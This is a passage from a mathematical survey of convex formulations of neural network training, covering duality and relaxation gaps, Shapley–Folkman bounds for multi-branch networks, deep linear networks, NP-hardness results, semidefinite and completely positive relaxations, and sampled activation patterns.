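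| $\beta$ | $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ | $P_1$ | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

A network with no neurons has objective 1, which is $(1-\beta)^2$ above the convex optimum. Each of the two neurons removes half of that difference, so a network with only one neuron leaves a gap of $\frac12(1-\beta)^2$. As the penalty goes to zero, the gap grows to $\frac12$, the squared error at the point where the neuron is inactive. When the penalty is strong, the output of the two-neuron network is also close to zero, so adding the second neuron lowers the objective only slightly.

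Training causes none of this gap. A run that ends at $c=1-\beta$ has reached a global optimum of the one-neuron problem, but at $\beta=0.1$ its objective is still more than three times $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. The difference from $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ alone is not enough to distinguish this run from a poor run of a wider network.

### The same problem can have different duality gaps

The relaxation gap depends on which convex problem we compare the network with, and the duality gap depends on which constraints receive multipliers. For the convex program of Pilanci and Ergen, the two gaps are equal at every width because $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ equals the value of the dual with multipliers on the outputs. That dual does not depend on the width, so its value in the example is $2\beta-\beta^2$ even for one neuron.

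Other ways of writing the problem separate the gaps. Replace the penalty in the two-point example by a cap, $\frac12(w^2+a^2)\le K$ with $0<K\le1$. The best single neuron has $c=K$ and loss $\frac12+\frac12(1-K)^2$. If only the cap gets a multiplier $\lambda$, the inner minimisation is the penalised one-neuron problem with $\beta=\lambda$, and the dual is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \frac12+\lambda-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}-\lambda K .$$

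The dual function reaches its maximum at $\lambda=1-K$, where it equals the network's loss, so the duality gap is zero. If we also assign multipliers to the outputs, the dual value for the same network and data falls to $(1-K/2)^2$, the loss of a two-neuron network that outputs $K/2$ at each point, and the gap becomes $K^2/4$. The dual with zero gap is less useful, because evaluating it at a single $\lambda$ requires solving a non-convex training problem.

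With weight decay, by contrast, the dual of a two-layer network has the same value with or without the rescaling, contrary to Ergen and Pilanci's claim. *Convex Regularization Behind Neural Reconstruction* (2020) also treats the rescaling as essential for a two-layer convolutional network, on the grounds that the original problem is non-convex, but non-convexity makes a duality gap possible and doesn't guarantee one.

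For networks with three or more layers, the dual without the rescaling fails. Multiplying every weight of a three-layer ReLU network without biases by $s>0$ scales the penalty by $s^2$ and the outputs by $s^3$. If the multipliers $v$ have a positive inner product with some output the network can produce, the Lagrangian therefore decreases without bound as $s$ grows. This leaves only vectors $v$ orthogonal to all possible outputs. If the network can fit the labels exactly, the dual value is then zero, a lower bound we already had.

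### A relaxation that is too loose

Bartan and Pilanci (2019), in *Convex Relaxations of Convolutional Neural Nets*, started from a single neuron with no outer weight and no penalty. They wrote its outputs as separate variables $z_i=(w\cdot x_i)_+$ and relaxed each equality to an inequality:

$$\min_{w,z}\ \sum_{i=1}^n(z_i-y_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge w\cdot x_i,\ \ z_i\ge0 .$$

This problem is convex and easy to solve. But when the labels are non-negative, $w=0$ and $z=y$ satisfy every constraint, so the optimal value is zero for any inputs. In the two-point example, the best neuron has a squared error of 1 on this scale, so the relaxation gap is 1. A penalty on $w$ would not help, because this solution already has $w=0$.

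Even when the gap is zero, solving the relaxation may not recover the network that produced the labels. Suppose the labels come from a teacher neuron $w^*$. The network optimum and the relaxed optimum are then both zero, but $w=0$ solves the relaxation as well as $w^*$ does. Bartan and Pilanci add a small random linear term $\varepsilon\,r\cdot w$, with $r$ Gaussian, which selects one of the tied solutions as $\varepsilon\to0$. For Gaussian inputs and $n$ at least a constant times the dimension $d$, they prove that the result is $w^*$ with probability close to one half, and otherwise the method typically returns zero. Repeating with new draws of $r$ raises the probability of success as high as desired. In their simulations, gradient descent on the original objective did better than the relaxation, but the difference shrank as the number of neurons increased from one to five. They also point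 out that one can recover $w^*$ by solving linear equations on the examples with positive labels, if there are enough of them.

A tighter relaxation takes the convex hull of what one neuron can produce. *Global Convergence of Frank Wolfe on One Hidden Layer Networks* (d'Aspremont and Pilanci, 2020) shows that this turns the single-neuron problem into a training problem for $n+2$ neurons with a limit on their total outer weight. Relaxing a narrow network this way therefore gives a wider network, as in the two-point example, where two neurons attain the convex optimum that one neuron cannot reach.

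### The Shapley–Folkman lemma and many branches

The exact two-layer result holds only if the network has enough neurons to close the gap completely. For deeper networks with many parallel parts, the gap may never close, but we can bound it using a more general geometric fact, that sums of many sets are nearly convex.

The set $\{0,1\}$ is not convex, but the averages of $I$ numbers from it are $0,1/I,2/I,\dots,1$, so every number between 0 and 1 is within $1/(2I)$ of such an average. The Shapley–Folkman lemma generalises this to sets $Y_1,\dots,Y_I$ in $m$-dimensional space. Any point in the convex hull of their sum can be written as a sum of one point from each set's convex hull, where all but at most $m$ of the points lie in the sets themselves, however large $I$ is.

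Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex*, applied the lemma to networks that average the outputs of $I$ separate branches. Each branch can be any continuous sub-network, of any depth, with its own weights $\theta_i$ from a closed, bounded and convex set. For labels $y=\pm1$, the problem is

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max\Bigl(0,\,1-\frac{y f(x)}{\tau}\Bigr)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^I h_i(\theta_i)\le K,\qquad f(x)=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^I f_i(\theta_i;x).$$

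The loss is the hinge loss with a margin parameter $\tau>0$, and the $h_i$ are continuous convex penalties such as weight decay. The dual has one multiplier, for the cap on the penalties.

The bound needs a measure of how non-convex a single branch is. At given weights $\theta$, compare two losses: the lowest loss of branch $i$ with a penalty of at most $h_i(\theta)$, and the lowest average loss over several weight vectors whose average is $\theta$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest amount by which the first exceeds the second, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{worst}}$ the largest $\Delta_i$. Assuming that $\tau$ exceeds $y f(x)$ for all allowed weights and almost all examples, the theorem is

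$$0\ \le\ \frac{\text{network optimum}-\text{dual optimum}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{worst}}}\ \le\ \frac2I .$$

The proof represents each choice of weights for branch $i$ as a point in the plane whose coordinates are the branch's penalty and loss, both divided by $I$. Let $Y_i$ be the set of these points. Adding one point from each $Y_i$ gives the penalty and loss of a whole network. The network optimum is the lowest loss in the sum of the sets with penalty at most $K$, and the dual optimum is the lowest loss in the convex hull of that sum under the same limit. By the lemma with $m=2$, all but at most two branches at the dual optimum correspond to actual weights. Replacing each of the others with an actual branch whose penalty is no larger raises the total loss by at most $\Delta_{\mathrm{worst}}/I$, so two replacements give the factor of 2 in the bound.

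This argument does not depend on the number of examples. The expectation can be taken over the population or the training sample, so the bound applies to both population and empirical risk. However, it bounds a ratio, so the gap itself shrinks only if $\Delta_{\mathrm{worst}}$ grows more slowly than $I$. Zhang and colleagues expect $\Delta_{\mathrm{worst}}$ to grow slowly because it concerns one branch at a time.

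### What the assumption on the hinge loss excludes

The condition $\tau>y f(x)$ keeps the loss above zero on every example, for any weights. The maximum in the hinge loss then has no effect, and the loss is $1-y f(x)/\tau$. This is linear in the output, so the expected loss is an average of separate branch losses, and the proof depends on this separation.

Suppose the loss is linear and all branches have the same architecture, weight set and penalty. For a fixed multiplier, every branch minimises the same expression, so $I$ copies of the best branch are optimal, and the dual optimum is the same for every $I$. Adding branches can still bring the network optimum closer to the dual optimum.

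The two-point example makes the loss of generality plain. Give each branch one neuron with signed weight $c_i$, and limit the average of the $|c_i|$ to $K$. Both labels are 1, so the average loss is

$$1-\frac{f(1)+f(-1)}{2\tau}=1-\frac{1}{2\tau I}\sum_{i=1}^I c_i\ \ge\ 1-\frac{K}{2\tau}.$$

A single neuron with $c=K$ attains this bound while outputting zero at $x=-1$. Adding a second neuron on that side lowers the objective by $(1-\beta)^2/2$ under squared loss, but does not lower it under the linear loss. The assumption therefore removes the benefit of having different neurons fit different inputs, which is what created the gap at width one.

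It also rules out ordinary successful training, because with the usual choice $\tau=1$ the hinge loss is zero on every example that the network classifies with a margin of at least 1. Zhang and colleagues leave an extension to general losses open and rely on experiments with $\tau=1$. They generated 1,000 examples in ten dimensions from a ReLU teacher with 11 hidden neurons, then trained student networks from 100 random starts at each width. Stochastic gradient descent came within $10^{-5}$ of the global minimum in 9 runs with 11 neurons, 30 runs with 16 and 75 runs with 21. These results are good evidence that wider networks are easier to train in this setting, but they concern the optimisation gap. The duality gap could be small even if training failed.

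Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that with infinitely many branches a deep network is as easy as convex optimisation. Their dual has a single unknown, but they acknowledge in a footnote that evaluating the dual is itself a hard problem. The capped one-neuron example has the same kind of dual and a gap of exactly zero, although its objective is non-convex.

### Bounds for squared loss, and Frank–Wolfe

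Squared loss does not separate over neurons, because each residual depends on all of them. d'Aspremont and Pilanci handle this by treating the $n$ outputs as constraints on a sum of neuron contributions. Splitting each equality into two inequalities gives $2n$ constraints, which raises the number of exceptional neurons from 2 to $2n+1$. The resulting error depends on the $2n+1$ largest outer weights. It vanishes if $n$ stays fixed while the number of neurons grows and the largest allowed weight shrinks to zero. For identical ReLU neurons, this result is weaker than the exact one, which closes the gap at a width of at most $n+1$ neurons. It is more useful for networks that mix different kinds of neurons.

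Their second bound applies to networks much narrower than $n$. It comes from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, the general method behind Bach's procedure of adding one neuron at a time under a cap $\delta$ on the total outer weight. At step $t$, the algorithm gives the new neuron weight $\pm\delta$ and averages it with the current network, with a share of $2/(t+1)$ for the new neuron. After $T$ iterations, d'Aspremont and Pilanci bound the excess over the convex optimum by

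$$\frac{4R^2\delta^2}{T+1},\qquad R^2=\max_{\|u\|\le1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n (u\cdot x_i)_+^2 ,$$

where the loss is the sum of squared errors without the factor $\frac12$. Since each iteration adds a fixed number of neurons, this limits how far a network of a given width must lie above the convex optimum.

A sampling argument is enough to show that a good narrow network exists. Suppose we draw $m$ neurons at random from an optimal wide network, with probabilities proportional to their absolute outer weights, and give each a weight of $\pm\delta/m$ (if the optimal total weight is below $\delta$, we use that total instead). The expected output equals the output of the wide network, so the expected excess in squared loss is the variance of the sampled output, which is at most $R^2\delta^2/m$. At least one draw must do no worse than this average. In the two-point example with $\delta=1$, we have $R=1$,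 and the actual gap at width one is $1/2$, compared with a sampling bound of 1 and a Frank–Wolfe bound of 2.

In Frank–Wolfe, the search for the next neuron also gives a certificate, an upper bound on how far the network's objective remains above the convex optimum. Both this certificate and the convergence bound need an exact search, which is NP-hard in general. d'Aspremont and Pilanci identify datasets for which the search becomes a convex problem. These include whitened data (transformed so that all singular values of the data matrix are equal) with no more inputs than dimensions. In trials with whitened Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, a necessary condition for this convex reformulation began to fail soon after the number of inputs $n$ passed 20.

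### Deep linear networks

A linear network has no activation function, so its output on the data is a product of matrices, $Z=XW_1W_2\cdots W_L$. The network can represent only linear functions, but its objective is non-convex in the weights. Its gaps have exact formulas in terms of singular values, the non-negative factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, and their sum is the nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$, which is convex in $Z$.

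Zhang and colleagues prove a zero duality gap for squared loss with the penalty

$$\frac{\gamma}{L}\Bigl(\|XW_1\|_{S_L}^L+\sum_{l=2}^L\|W_l\|_{S_L}^L\Bigr),$$

where $\|W\|_{S_L}^L$ is the sum of the $L$-th powers of the singular values of $W$. The theorem holds for any depth $L\ge2$. It requires the narrowest hidden layer, of width $k$, to be no wider than the input dimension, the output dimension or the number of examples. It also requires $0\le\gamma<\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the part of the label matrix $Y$ that a linear function of the inputs can fit.

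The choice of penalty does most of the work. Among all ways to factor a given $Z$ into layers, the cheapest has a penalty of exactly $\gamma\|Z\|_*$. Training therefore amounts to

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}Z\le k}\ \frac12\|Y-Z\|_F^2+\gamma\|Z\|_* ,$$

with the columns of $Z$ restricted to combinations of the columns of $X$. Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The rank limit is still non-convex, but the dual leaves it inside the inner minimisation, where keeping the $k$ largest singular values solves the problem exactly. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots$ are the singular values of the fittable part of $Y$, both optima equal $\frac12\|Y\|_F^2-\frac12\sum_{i\le k}(\sigma_i-\gamma)_+^2$. In numerical tests with three layers and $100\times100$ random labels, the two computed optima matched up to small numerical errors.

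A zero duality gap does not imply that every natural convex relaxation is exact. For example, let the inputs be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the labels equal to the inputs, $L=2$, and the hidden layer a single neuron. Both singular values are 1, so the network optimum is $1-\frac12(1-\gamma)^2=\frac12+\gamma-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}$, the same formula as $P_1$ in the ReLU example. The duality gap is zero. But dropping the rank limit gives an ordinary nuclear-norm problem whose optimum is only $2\gamma-\gamma^2$, so the relaxation gap is $(1-\gamma)^2/2$.

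The penalty also differs from the usual weight decay because its first term applies to $XW_1$ instead of $W_1$ and its exponent rises with depth. The two coincide only when the network has two layers and the inputs satisfy $X^{\top}X=I$.

### Why depth opens a gap and parallel branches close it

With ordinary weight decay, deep linear networks do have a duality gap. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, studied the limit of a vanishing penalty, where the task is to fit the labels exactly with the smallest weights. For sufficiently wide hidden layers, they prove that the smallest value of $\frac12\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2$ is

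$$\frac L2\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are now the singular values of $X^{\dagger}Y$, the smallest linear map that fits the labels ($X^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$). For two layers this is the nuclear norm. For three or more, the exponent is below 1 and the cost is no longer convex. It favours maps of low rank, because one large singular value costs less than several small ones with the same sum.

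To obtain a useful dual, Wang and colleagues first rescale the problem. They cap the Frobenius norm $\|W_l\|_F$ of each of the first $L-2$ layers at $t$, cap the weight vector of each neuron in the last hidden layer at length 1, and minimise the total length of the outgoing weight vectors. The network and dual optima are then

$$P(t)=t^{-(L-2)}\Bigl(\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}\Bigr)^{L/2},\qquad D(t)=t^{-(L-2)}\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

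With three layers, $t=1$ and two singular values equal to 1, we get $P=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ and $D=2$. $P$ is larger because both directions in a standard network share the same first layer, whose norm is at most 1, so each direction gets a factor of only $1/\sqrt2$. The last layer then needs a factor of $\sqrt2$ in each direction, for a total of $2\sqrt2$. In the dual of the dual, each neuron of the last hidden layer has its own copy of the earlier layers, with its own cap of 1, so the last layer needs a factor of only 1 in each direction, for a total of 2.

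This example contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that $P(t)=D(t)$ exactly when the singular values are equal. For $L\ge3$, their own formulas give $P(t)=D(t)$ only when at most one singular value is non-zero. The gap is therefore more common than they state, because it is present whenever the fitted map has rank two or more.

Wang and colleagues close the gap by building the network as the dual suggests, as a sum of parallel branches with separate weights. Branches alone are not enough, because under weight decay the penalty on each branch is still proportional to the power $2/L$ of its output scale. They therefore also replace the squared norms with $L$-th powers, $\frac12\sum\|W_{l,j}\|_F^L$ over all layers $l$ and branches $j$. Multiplying a branch's weights by $s$ then multiplies both its output and its penalty by $s^L$, so the penalty is proportional to the output scale. With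 $K$ outputs and $n$ examples, at most $Kn+1$ branches are needed, by the same Carathéodory argument as for two layers. The theorem covers linear and ReLU networks of any depth. Two-layer networks need no change, because each hidden neuron is already a separate branch.

Other penalties can also give a zero gap. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) rescales only the last two layers of each parallel ReLU branch, so the two-layer argument still applies. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves a zero gap for parallel networks of threshold neurons, which output one of two values, also with finitely many branches.

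These theorems close the gap by changing the training problem. For linear networks, the new penalty gives a multiple of the nuclear norm, which removes the stronger preference for low rank that depth creates under weight decay. The convex problem may also remain hard to solve, since it involves searching over all the weights of a deep branch. For standard three-layer ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues prove that the rescaled problem has zero gap when the output is scalar and all inputs are multiples of one vector. They do not determine the gap for general data or for greater depth.

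## The cost of solving the convex program, and the error of cheaper versions

A convex problem has no spurious local minima, but solving one can still take far too long. The time depends on the number of variables and on how hard the constraints are to check. The exact program for two-layer ReLU networks has two vectors of variables for every activation pattern, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the input dimension. As before, losses are sums over the examples.

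### Counting activation patterns

A neuron's pattern changes only when its weight vector $w$ crosses one of the $n$ hyperplanes $w\cdot x_i=0$. These hyperplanes cut the space of weight vectors into cones, one for each pattern. If the inputs span $r$ dimensions, Ergen and Pilanci bound the number of patterns $G$ by

$$G\ \le\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\ \le\ 2r\Bigl(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Bigr)^{r}.$$

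The first bound is exact for inputs in general position, not counting patterns that occur only on the boundary between cones. In the plane it equals $2n$, which is six for three inputs. The inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$ have only four patterns because the first two define the same hyperplane.

For 300 inputs in ten dimensions, the first bound is about $9.6\times10^{16}$. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}\approx2\times10^{90}$ lists of zeros and ones, but the convex program would still have $2dG\approx1.9\times10^{18}$ variables. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) gives about $30^{10}$, or $6\times10^{14}$, variables for this case. That figure is $(n/d)^d$ without the constants, so it is too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

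Ergen and Pilanci give a solving time of order $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$ with standard interior-point solvers. For fixed $r$ this is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent grows with $r$. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the time by 64 when $r=2$ and by about a billion when $r=10$. Solving the case of 300 inputs in ten dimensions would take on the order of $10^{50}$ steps.

Some architectures keep the rank low. A $3\times3$ convolutional filter on a single-channel image takes nine numbers at a time, so $r\le9$ however large the image is. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) classifies such networks as trainable in polynomial time, but $r=9$ still gives an exponent of 27 in the formula above.

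Sparse neurons reduce the number of patterns much further. If each neuron may use only $s$ of the $d$ input coordinates, we can choose the coordinates first and then count patterns in $s$ dimensions, as in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025). For $n=300$, $d=10$ and $s=2$, there are 45 pairs of coordinates with at most 600 patterns each, so at most 27,000 patterns in total. However, this restriction changes the training problem and can raise its optimum.

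### Which training problems are NP-hard

Most hardness results concern narrow networks trained without a penalty. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) varies the number of neurons and lets the dimension grow. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) keeps the dimension fixed. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) studies how the time needed to train a single neuron depends on $d$. The lower bounds of the form $n^{\Omega(d)}$ assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that satisfiability problems in logic need exponential time.

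| Hidden neurons | Input dimension | Can the network fit the labels exactly? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrestricted | Yes | Polynomial time, by linear programming | Goel and colleagues |
| 1 | Unrestricted | Not necessarily | NP-hard, even to approximate within a large factor | Goel and colleagues |
| 1 | $d$ | Not necessarily | Time at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ | *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* |
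| Any fixed number from 2 | Unrestricted | Yes | NP-hard | Goel and colleagues |
| Any fixed number from 4 | $d$ | Yes | Time at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ | Froese and Hertrich |
| Unrestricted, but below $n$ | Any fixed number from 2 | Yes | NP-hard | Froese and Hertrich |

When the lowest error is zero, an approximation within any constant factor must also have zero error. So for the rows marked "Yes" and "NP-hard", no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any multiplicative approximation unless P = NP. Additive approximation is easier. When weights and labels are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest average squared error in time $2^{O(k^5/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the data, where $k$ is the number of neurons.

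The two-dimensional result is the most surprising, because each neuron with a bias has at most $n^2-n+2$ patterns to choose from. The difficulty comes from choosing patterns for many neurons jointly. Froese and Hertrich encode a logic puzzle in the data. Four neurons can form a "levee", a function that is 1 along a straight strip of the plane and falls to 0 on both sides. They place data points so that any four neurons that fit them must form a levee in one of a few allowed directions. The direction of each levee is then a discrete choice, and further data points require these choices to be consistent.

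*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training remains NP-hard when the network also applies a ReLU to its output, but gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the input dimension is fixed. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of neurons in a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard in every fixed input dimension, even one.

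None of this contradicts the convex program, which can be solved in polynomial time for $d=2$. Froese and Hertrich point out that the program includes a penalty and may require as many neurons as there are examples. Ergen and Pilanci write that its exponential dependence on $d$ cannot improve unless P = NP, "even for $m=2$", but a hardness result for two neurons does not establish hardness for the wide networks the program describes. Without a penalty, a network with $n$ neurons can fit any consistent labels, so the difficulty for wide networks must come from the penalty.

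The first dual shows how. All-zero weights are optimal for a wide network exactly when $v=y$ satisfies the dual constraint, meaning that no neuron's outputs correlate with the labels by more than $\beta$. If all labels are positive, we can write $(u\cdot x_i)_+$ as the larger of $0$ and $u\cdot x_i$ and get

$$\max_{\|u\|\le1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i(u\cdot x_i)_+\ =\ \max_{b\in\{0,1\}^n}\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n b_i\,y_i\,x_i\Bigr\| .$$

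Just deciding whether training should leave the weights at zero requires finding the subset of the vectors $y_ix_i$ with the longest sum. In the two-point example, the possible sums are $0$, $1$ and $-1$, so the threshold is $\beta=1$. In many dimensions, the search resembles Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, prove that approximating the training problem with weight decay is as hard as Max-Cut, and in special cases equivalent to it. They solve the problem exactly in polynomial time when inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels do not. In this case, adding another input of the same class always lengthens the sum, so the best subset is the whole class. If the only condition is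 that inputs from different classes are negatively correlated, their algorithm has a relative error of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}-1\approx0.253$. For general data, the error depends on the geometry of the inputs.

### Convex forms that do not list the patterns

Every minimisation problem has a convex form. Minimising $F(\theta)$ gives the same value as minimising the linear objective $t$ over the convex hull of all points $(\theta,t)$ with $t\ge F(\theta)$. The difficulty is then in describing the hull. Several exact reformulations of network training do something similar with sets of matrices.

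A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it is a sum of terms $zz^\top$, and completely positive if it is such a sum where every $z$ has only nonnegative entries. A matrix $A$ is copositive if $z^\top Az\ge0$ for every $z$ with only nonnegative entries. Each of these three types of matrix forms a convex cone. We can quickly test whether a matrix is positive semidefinite by computing its eigenvalues, but optimising over either of the other two cones is NP-hard.

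Completely positive matrices appear when the network has several outputs. For fixed inner weights, finding the best outer weights is an ordinary regression problem with an explicit solution. Substituting it leaves an objective that depends on the hidden neurons only through the matrices $ww^\top$. With labels in a matrix $Y$, Sahiner and colleagues obtain

$$\min_{U_g\in\mathcal C_g}\ \frac12\operatorname{tr}\Bigl(Y^\top\Bigl(I+2\sum_g D_gXU_gX^\top D_g\Bigr)^{-1}Y\Bigr)+\beta^2\sum_g\operatorname{tr}U_g ,$$

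where $\mathcal C_g$ is the convex hull of the matrices $uu^\top$ with $u\in K_g$, and $U_g$ is the sum of $ww^\top/(2\beta)$ over the neurons with pattern $g$. In the two-point example, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are just non-negative numbers. Each contributes $\frac{1}{2(1+2U_g)}+\beta^2U_g$, which is lowest at $1+2U_g=1/\beta$, and the total is again $2\beta-\beta^2$. In higher dimensions the sets $\mathcal C_g$ are the obstacle, and the program still lists the patterns.

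A natural relaxation replaces $\mathcal C_g$ by the positive semidefinite matrices $U$ for which $(2D_g-I)XUX^\top(2D_g-I)$ has no negative entries. Sahiner and colleagues state that such a relaxation is tight when $d\le4$. This is true for the completely positive cone itself, but for general data tightness also depends on the number of inputs. Take the five inputs $(1,\cos t,\sin t)$ at equally spaced angles $t$, and the pattern with all of them active. Their inner products $1+\cos(t-t')$ are never negative, so $U=I$ satisfies the relaxed constraints. But every $u$ with $Xu\ge0$ satisfies $u_2^2+u_3^2\le1.53\,u_1^2$, so any sum $U$ of such matrices $uu^\top$ satisfies $U_{22}+U_{33}\le1.53\,U_{11}$. The identity violates this inequality because $2>1.53$, so the relaxation is loose for these five inputs even though $d=3$.

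*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) avoids the patterns. It splits each neuron's weighted sums into a positive and a negative part, $Xw=s-t$ with $s,t\ge0$ and $s\cdot t=0$, so that $s=(Xw)_+$. It then stacks $s$, $t$, $w$ and the neuron's outer weights into one vector $\lambda$, and optimises over the sum of $\lambda\lambda^\top$ across neurons. For 300 inputs in ten dimensions and one output, the variable is a single matrix with 611 rows, compared with $10^{18}$ variables in the pattern program. The difficulty is that the block for $s$ and $t$ must be completely positive.

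Replacing that condition with "positive semidefinite with no negative entries" gives a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time. Its value is a lower bound on the network optimum at every width. Prakhya and colleagues compared this bound with the best of five runs of stochastic gradient descent on networks with 300 neurons. On 60 points arranged in spirals, the bound was 16.24 and training reached 16.59 when the penalty constant was 0.1. When the constant was 0.01, the bound was 11.66, which is 77% of the 15.16 that training reached.

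They caution that 300 neurons may be too few to reach the convex optimum, because their own bound on the critical width grows with $n^2$. Sahiner and colleagues' bound for $c$ outputs is $nc+1$, which is 181 for the spirals, so 300 neurons are enough. The difference must come from a loose relaxation, from training that stopped above the optimum, or from both. Solving time is the larger practical obstacle. Solving the convex program took 15 to 26 minutes for the spirals and up to 43 hours for 1,000 handwritten digits reduced to 20 features.

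Newer versions cover other architectures. Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, treat deep linear networks without a penalty. The size of their program does not depend on the depth or the number of examples, but its matrix has 1,201 rows even with ten inputs and ten outputs. The convex form looks harder to solve than the original non-convex problem, which a singular value decomposition solves directly, and Prakhya and Yurtsever present the value of the convex form as structural. If several linear maps are optimal, the program may also return an average of them whose rank is too high for the network.

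Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, give an exact completely positive program for networks of any depth whose weights come from a finite list. They say the problem is still hard, with the difficulty now in the cone constraint, and they use an Ising machine, a device that looks for low-energy settings of binary variables, for the hard search. They report 94.95% accuracy on small images of clothing, but accuracy doesn't measure how close the weights came to the optimum.

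### Sampling the patterns

To reduce computation, researchers commonly omit most of the activation patterns from the convex program. They draw random Gaussian vectors, record the activation pattern of each, and solve the program with only those patterns. Omitting a pattern is equivalent to setting $p_g=q_g=0$, so the value of this sampled convex program can never be lower than $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. The sampled program is therefore a restriction, although Kim and Pilanci, like much of the literature, call it a relaxation. Its solution is an actual network, and its value is an upper bound on the optimum of a sufficiently wide network. A semidefinite relaxation gives a lower bound on the same optimum, so solving both can bracket it.

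In the two-point example, each draw gives one of the two patterns with equal probability. If all draws give the same pattern, the sampled value is $P_1$, the optimum for a single neuron. With ten draws, this happens with probability $1/512$.

In general, let $\theta_{\min}$ be the smallest probability with which one draw finds any given pattern. The chance of missing that pattern in $N$ draws is at most $e^{-N\theta_{\min}}$. Adding this up over all $G$ patterns shows that

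$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\theta_{\min}}\log\frac{G}{\varepsilon}$$

draws find every pattern with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is Ergen and Pilanci's bound in slightly different notation. Their worked examples measure angles in radians where the theorem requires probabilities, and so understate the number of draws by a factor of $2\pi$. For the inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$, the narrowest cones span 45 degrees, so $\theta_{\min}=1/8$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the correct bound is 48 draws. The radian version gives 8, and eight draws miss a given 45-degree cone about a third of the time.

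Since $\theta_{\min}$ is at most $1/G$, the bound on the number of draws is always larger than the number of patterns. Two nearly parallel inputs make it much larger, because only a very thin cone of weight vectors separates them. Finding every pattern is infeasible for 300 inputs in ten dimensions, so the useful question is how much error we introduce by missing nearly all of them.

### Kim and Pilanci's approximation theorem

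Kim and Pilanci answer this for random inputs. They assume that the entries of $X$ are independent standard Gaussians, that $n/d=c\ge1$ stays constant, and that $d$ is sufficiently large. The labels can be arbitrary. Let $\tilde P$ be the value of the sampled program with $N$ patterns, where $2N$ is at least $m^*$ and at least $320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)$. Then, with high probability,

$$P_{\mathrm{cvx}}\ \le\ \tilde P\ \le\ C\sqrt{\log 2n}\;P_{\mathrm{cvx}} ,$$

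where $C$ depends on $c$ but not on $n$. Apart from the requirement involving $m^*$, the number of patterns grows only logarithmically with $n$.

The proof first drops the cone constraints. Each pattern then needs only one unrestricted vector $w_g$, and the problem is a plain group Lasso. For the program with all patterns, inserting a multiple of $y$ into the dual gives a lower bound of about $\beta\|y\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. For the sampled program, an explicit solution gives an upper bound. Let $M$ be the average of $D_gXX^\top D_g$ over the sampled patterns. If $M$ is invertible, the vectors

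$$w_g=\frac1N X^\top D_gM^{-1}y$$

fit the labels exactly, and their total length is at most $\sqrt{y^\top M^{-1}y}$. The objective is then at most $\beta\|y\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M)}$. Both bounds are proportional to $\beta\|y\|$, so their ratio depends only on the eigenvalues. For Gaussian inputs with enough sampled patterns, the largest and smallest eigenvalues are both of order $d$, and the ratio is bounded by a constant.

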